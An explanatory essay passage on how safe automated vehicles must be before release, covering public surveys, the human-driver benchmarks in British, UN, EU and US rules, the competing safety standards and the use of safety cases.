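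Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. The average ratio for deaths was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China, and the average for injuries was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China. The researchers also told 120 other Koreans that a self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average human driver. This group accepted the taxi's risks about as readily as another group accepted those of a human-driven taxi, but found the self-driving taxi more frightening. None of the samples was nationally representative. Interviewers for the two main surveys approached people in places such as parks and shopping malls, and the taxi study used young volunteers.

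The answers look less workable as a standard when compared with the actual risk of traffic. In South Korea, about 8.5 people per 100,000 died on the roads each year, which is eight times the risk that half of the respondents would accept from *human* driving. In China, the actual risk was about 90 times what half would accept, yet people in both countries still travel by road. Since tiny probabilities are hard to judge, the ratio between the two groups' answers is probably more informative than either group's answers alone.

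Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, suspected that these demands came from overconfidence and *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it is as good as a person. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,745 Americans. They asked half what share of the average driver's accidents a self-driving Uber or Lyft would have to avoid before they would ride in it, and asked the other half the same question about a human driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average, the level at which the cars are released in RAND's model. Respondents' median estimate was that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Those who thought more highly of their own driving also wanted the self-driving car to be safer.

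That scale didn't let people describe themselves as worse than average, so a second survey, of 896 Americans, used percentiles. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers. Respondents were again more demanding of a self-driving car than of a human driver, although the question was confusing because it explained safety as a lower chance of dying and then asked for a percentile.

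Shariff and colleagues told half of 1,925 online workers about the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to think they are better than average. Those people rated themselves at about the 61st percentile instead of the 73rd and demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not fall significantly. Overconfidence is therefore probably not the main reason people ask so much of machines, even though overconfident people tend to ask for more.

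Another possible reason is that people react especially badly when something meant to protect them causes harm. Shariff and colleagues describe earlier research in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. The second vaccine is better if being harmed by it is no worse than being left unprotected. Companies that promise safety may provoke the same reaction when their cars kill someone.

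AAA's polls measure how many people fear self-driving cars, not how safe people require the cars to be. The share of Americans too afraid to ride in one rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after the Uber crash. In early 2025 it was still about six in ten, and only 13% said they would trust such a car. Koopman wrote in 2026 that these concerns persist and that people now also worry about jobs.

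Such surveys help predict whether people will ride in the cars and whether voters will tolerate them. This matters even if the only goal is to reduce deaths, because a safer car prevents no deaths if people refuse to use it. But stated demands are only a rough guide to behaviour, as the answers about ordinary traffic show, and many people already pay to ride in Waymo's cars.

Surveys can't settle what is right. If people overrate their own driving and so reject a car that would halve road deaths, their mistake leads to deaths the car would have prevented, including those of people who never answered the survey. If 95% of the public were happy with a car that put wheelchair users in more danger, their approval would not make the extra danger fair. Liu, Wang and Vincent call acceptable risk a political matter and do not intend their thresholds for immediate use by regulators.

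### The human driver in each rule

Germany's ethics commission did not specify a kind of driver, so the benchmark for its positive balance of risks is human driving as a whole, including drunk and reckless driving.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The second aim resembles the German one. The phrase about drivers echoes British criminal law, which makes it an offence to drive worse than a competent and careful driver would. A court can apply that test to one drive by looking at what the driver did. Turning the test into a failure rate is much harder, because nobody records crashes separately for careful drivers, and a crash is often the evidence that the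 driver who caused it wasn't careful. The Act's strictness in practice will therefore depend on the principles. The government asked for evidence on them in 2025 and planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

UN Regulation 157, which dates from 2020, covers systems that drive a car in its lane on motorways. It requires them to avoid any crash that a competent and careful driver would avoid. Its guidance assumes that this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach full force, which slows the car at 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity.

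The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 requires that fully automated vehicles pose no unreasonable risk compared with human-driven vehicles doing similar work. It suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, although manufacturers may justify another measure. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, less than half the American rate. By the 3/*n* rule, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show that its vehicles meet this limit. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would take more than three years to accumulate those hours.

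The verdict on a crash can reverse depending on whether regulators choose an average driver or an attentive one as the standard. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph on a motorway when the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped car 110 feet away. The automated system takes 1.5 seconds to start braking. The attentive driver in Regulation 157 takes 1.15 seconds, and the average driver, counting those who are tired or looking at a phone, takes 2 seconds. All three then brake equally hard.

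| Driver | Delay before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver | 1.15 seconds | Stops about 8 feet short |
| Automated system | 1.5 seconds | Hits the stopped car at 13 mph |
| Average driver | 2 seconds | Hits the stopped car at 26 mph |

The system does much better than the average driver, but it has a crash that an attentive driver would have avoided. Both comparisons leave out the time before the stopped car came into view, when a careful driver might have left a longer gap.

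### Where the new rules stand

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the systems must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and may not rely on learning that changes them in real time. Any learning system approved under these rules would therefore have to be locked. Countries such as Canada still have to put the rules into their own law before they are binding there.

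The new rules rely less on fixed tests than the braking model in Regulation 157 might suggest. A report on GlobalAutoRegs about the forum's March session says the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, evidence and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail tests. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, an official of that international motoring federation calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and cautions against treating them as a definitive validation of the technology.

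The United States has no federal standard for how well an automated car must drive. On 30 July 2026, the road safety regulator, NHTSA, announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to help develop one, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said he wanted standards for specific driving skills within the first year. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that NHTSA also plans an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a step before any formal proposal, on how to assess the cars' performance. In June the agency had withdrawn a proposed national programme for overseeing automated cars, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Streetsblog USA has proposed that the performance standards also cover how cars behave when ordinary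 rules don't apply, for example when a police officer waves traffic through a red light.

American law requires vehicle standards to be objective. In *SAE ATS Keynote*, Morrison called the UN framework "not nearly robust enough for US regulations". He wants tests that any laboratory can repeat.

Commercial release is going ahead in the meantime. On the day of the announcement, NHTSA allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 of its robotaxis a year for two years, under extra oversight, although they have no manual controls. Morrison justified this by saying that their design is as safe as that of a vehicle that meets all existing federal standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors. That test compares the robotaxi with other vehicles rather than with a human driver.

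### Average, attentive, professional or ten times safer

The best argument for using the *average* driver as the standard is that the average describes the traffic the machine will replace. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) points out that whenever a safer-than-average car stays off the road, somebody who may be drunk or exhausted drives that distance instead. Regulators can also estimate the average from crash records. The main difficulty is that a car could beat the average and still drive dangerously in some situations. Changing Lanes objects that the argument for this standard would justify releasing any system that beats the average, however the system behaves around children.

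A sober and attentive driver is closer than the average driver to what the law already expects of everyone. Someone who drives carefully also shouldn't have to accept a worse driver when switching to a robotaxi. Waymo uses an imagined driver of this kind, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on"). But nobody can calculate such a driver's failure rate from crash records, and as with any counterfactual driver model, the result depends on the assumed reaction time. Koopman also criticises NIEON for considering only how a driver responds once a conflict is visible. A driver who speeds past a school could do well by that measure if they react quickly enough.

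The *professional* standard is meant to cover that earlier behaviour. Koopman asks that automated cars avoid crashes as well as a competent commercial driver would. Robotaxis carry paying passengers, and people already judge a bus driver who hits a child near a school more harshly than an ordinary motorist who does the same. By this standard, the question in Waymo's Santa Monica crash is whether the car should have slowed before the child appeared.

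A professional standard has to describe conduct, because professional drivers' crash rates would be a poor benchmark. In Cummings's figures, Uber and Lyft drivers crash about six times as often per mile as drivers in general, so a company could find their rate easier to beat than the general one.

Changing Lanes is sympathetic to the professional standard but argues that it is hard to apply. Two good bus drivers may choose different speeds on the same street, and courts usually decide what was reasonable only after a crash, while engineers need to know beforehand. If regulators treat every crash as proof that the car should have been more careful, no car can pass. Companies might also respond by avoiding complicated streets, even where their cars would reduce harm.

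Changing Lanes proposes fixed requirements for places where the danger is obvious, such as school zones during operating hours and construction sites. Elsewhere, companies would have to disclose what the car perceived and how it responded, and regulators would commit in advance not to treat every bad outcome as the car's fault. This is a sensible compromise, since the danger of a school zone in the morning is clear beforehand. It doesn't settle harder cases, such as a quiet street where a child might be playing behind a van.

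The *ten times safer* standard comes from Families for Safe Streets. In support of it, Changing Lanes argues that "competent and careful" is too low a bar because human driving killed more than 40,000 people and injured about 2.4 million on American roads in 2023. But those totals include crashes caused by drunk and reckless drivers, so they are a better argument against using the average driver as a benchmark than against using a careful one.

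A stronger argument is that a large margin protects against mistakes in the comparison. If a company believes its cars are ten times safer than human drivers and is wrong by a factor of five, they are still twice as safe. The margin also makes it less important which human driver is used for comparison, because a car ten times safer than the average driver would still be safer than a driver who is three times safer than average.

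Requiring cars to kill people at no more than a tenth of the human rate has two main difficulties. People would die while a car four times safer than human drivers waited for full release, and it would be hard to prove that a car meets the standard. To show this with 95% confidence, a company would have to drive about 2.75 billion miles without a death. Injuries are common enough to count, but a car might reduce them more than it reduces deaths. If only one company could meet the standard, it could also gain a near monopoly, although competitors could still enter through the supervised pilot stages. Families for Safe Streets also wants regulators to review, suspend or revoke the permits of cars that persistently break the law, even if nobody is hurt.

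### Safety cases

Under the new UN rules, a manufacturer has to make a *safety case*, the kind of structured argument that Waymo uses to decide on release. It starts with a main claim, such as "this car poses no unreasonable risk on these streets". The manufacturer divides that into smaller claims and gives evidence for each:

- To show that the car detects pedestrians, it might provide results from recorded streets and a test track, including children who are partly hidden.
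- To show that its simulator is realistic, it might compare simulated braking with braking on real roads.
- To show that the car stays safe when a sensor breaks, it might disconnect each sensor in turn and record what the car does.
- To show that it will notice problems after release, it might describe who reviews crashes and what would make them stop the fleet.

A reviewer then looks for missing evidence and hidden assumptions. If all the pedestrian tests took place in daylight, the manufacturer has to run some at night or keep the cars off the road after dark.

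A safety case can include a failure rate as evidence but doesn't rest on it alone, which helps with dangers too rare to appear in a test. A five-million-mile test would probably have missed the flaw that made Cruise's car drag a pedestrian, but a reviewer could have asked how the car detects where a person is after hitting them. Reviewers might not have thought of that question, but asking it doesn't require millions of miles of driving.

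The UN rules also require audits of how the manufacturer manages safety throughout the system's life. According to UN News (2026), test environments must meet strict credibility criteria, cars must record safety-related data, and manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting performance after release.

The main objection to a safety case is that it is harder to check than a number. A laboratory can repeat a braking test and get the same result, but two competent reviewers may disagree about whether an argument is convincing. The manufacturer also writes the case, chooses most of the evidence and knows far more about the system than the reviewer. Even if it is sincere, it may overlook evidence against its own argument. These problems are worse if nobody independent has the power to reject the case. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* describes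 a bill in Congress that would require manufacturers of automated trucks to lead their own safety cases instead of meeting a federally driven standard. It also reports that Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, doesn't want the work of NHTSA's new consortium to replace binding federal rules.

Koopman argues that a car can be free of "unreasonable risk", as regulators usually apply the term in recalls, and still be more dangerous than the drivers it replaces. He imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. Engineers might find no defect, but the roads would be more dangerous than they are now, because most drivers today are older and safer. A safety case therefore still needs a claim about whether the cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

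Such a claim also makes the case easier to check after release. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its cars will have no more than one reported crash per million miles, and they have four in the first million. If the claim were true, a result that bad would happen only about 2% of the time. The regulator would have good reason to stop the fleet from growing until the manufacturer finds which part of its argument was wrong.
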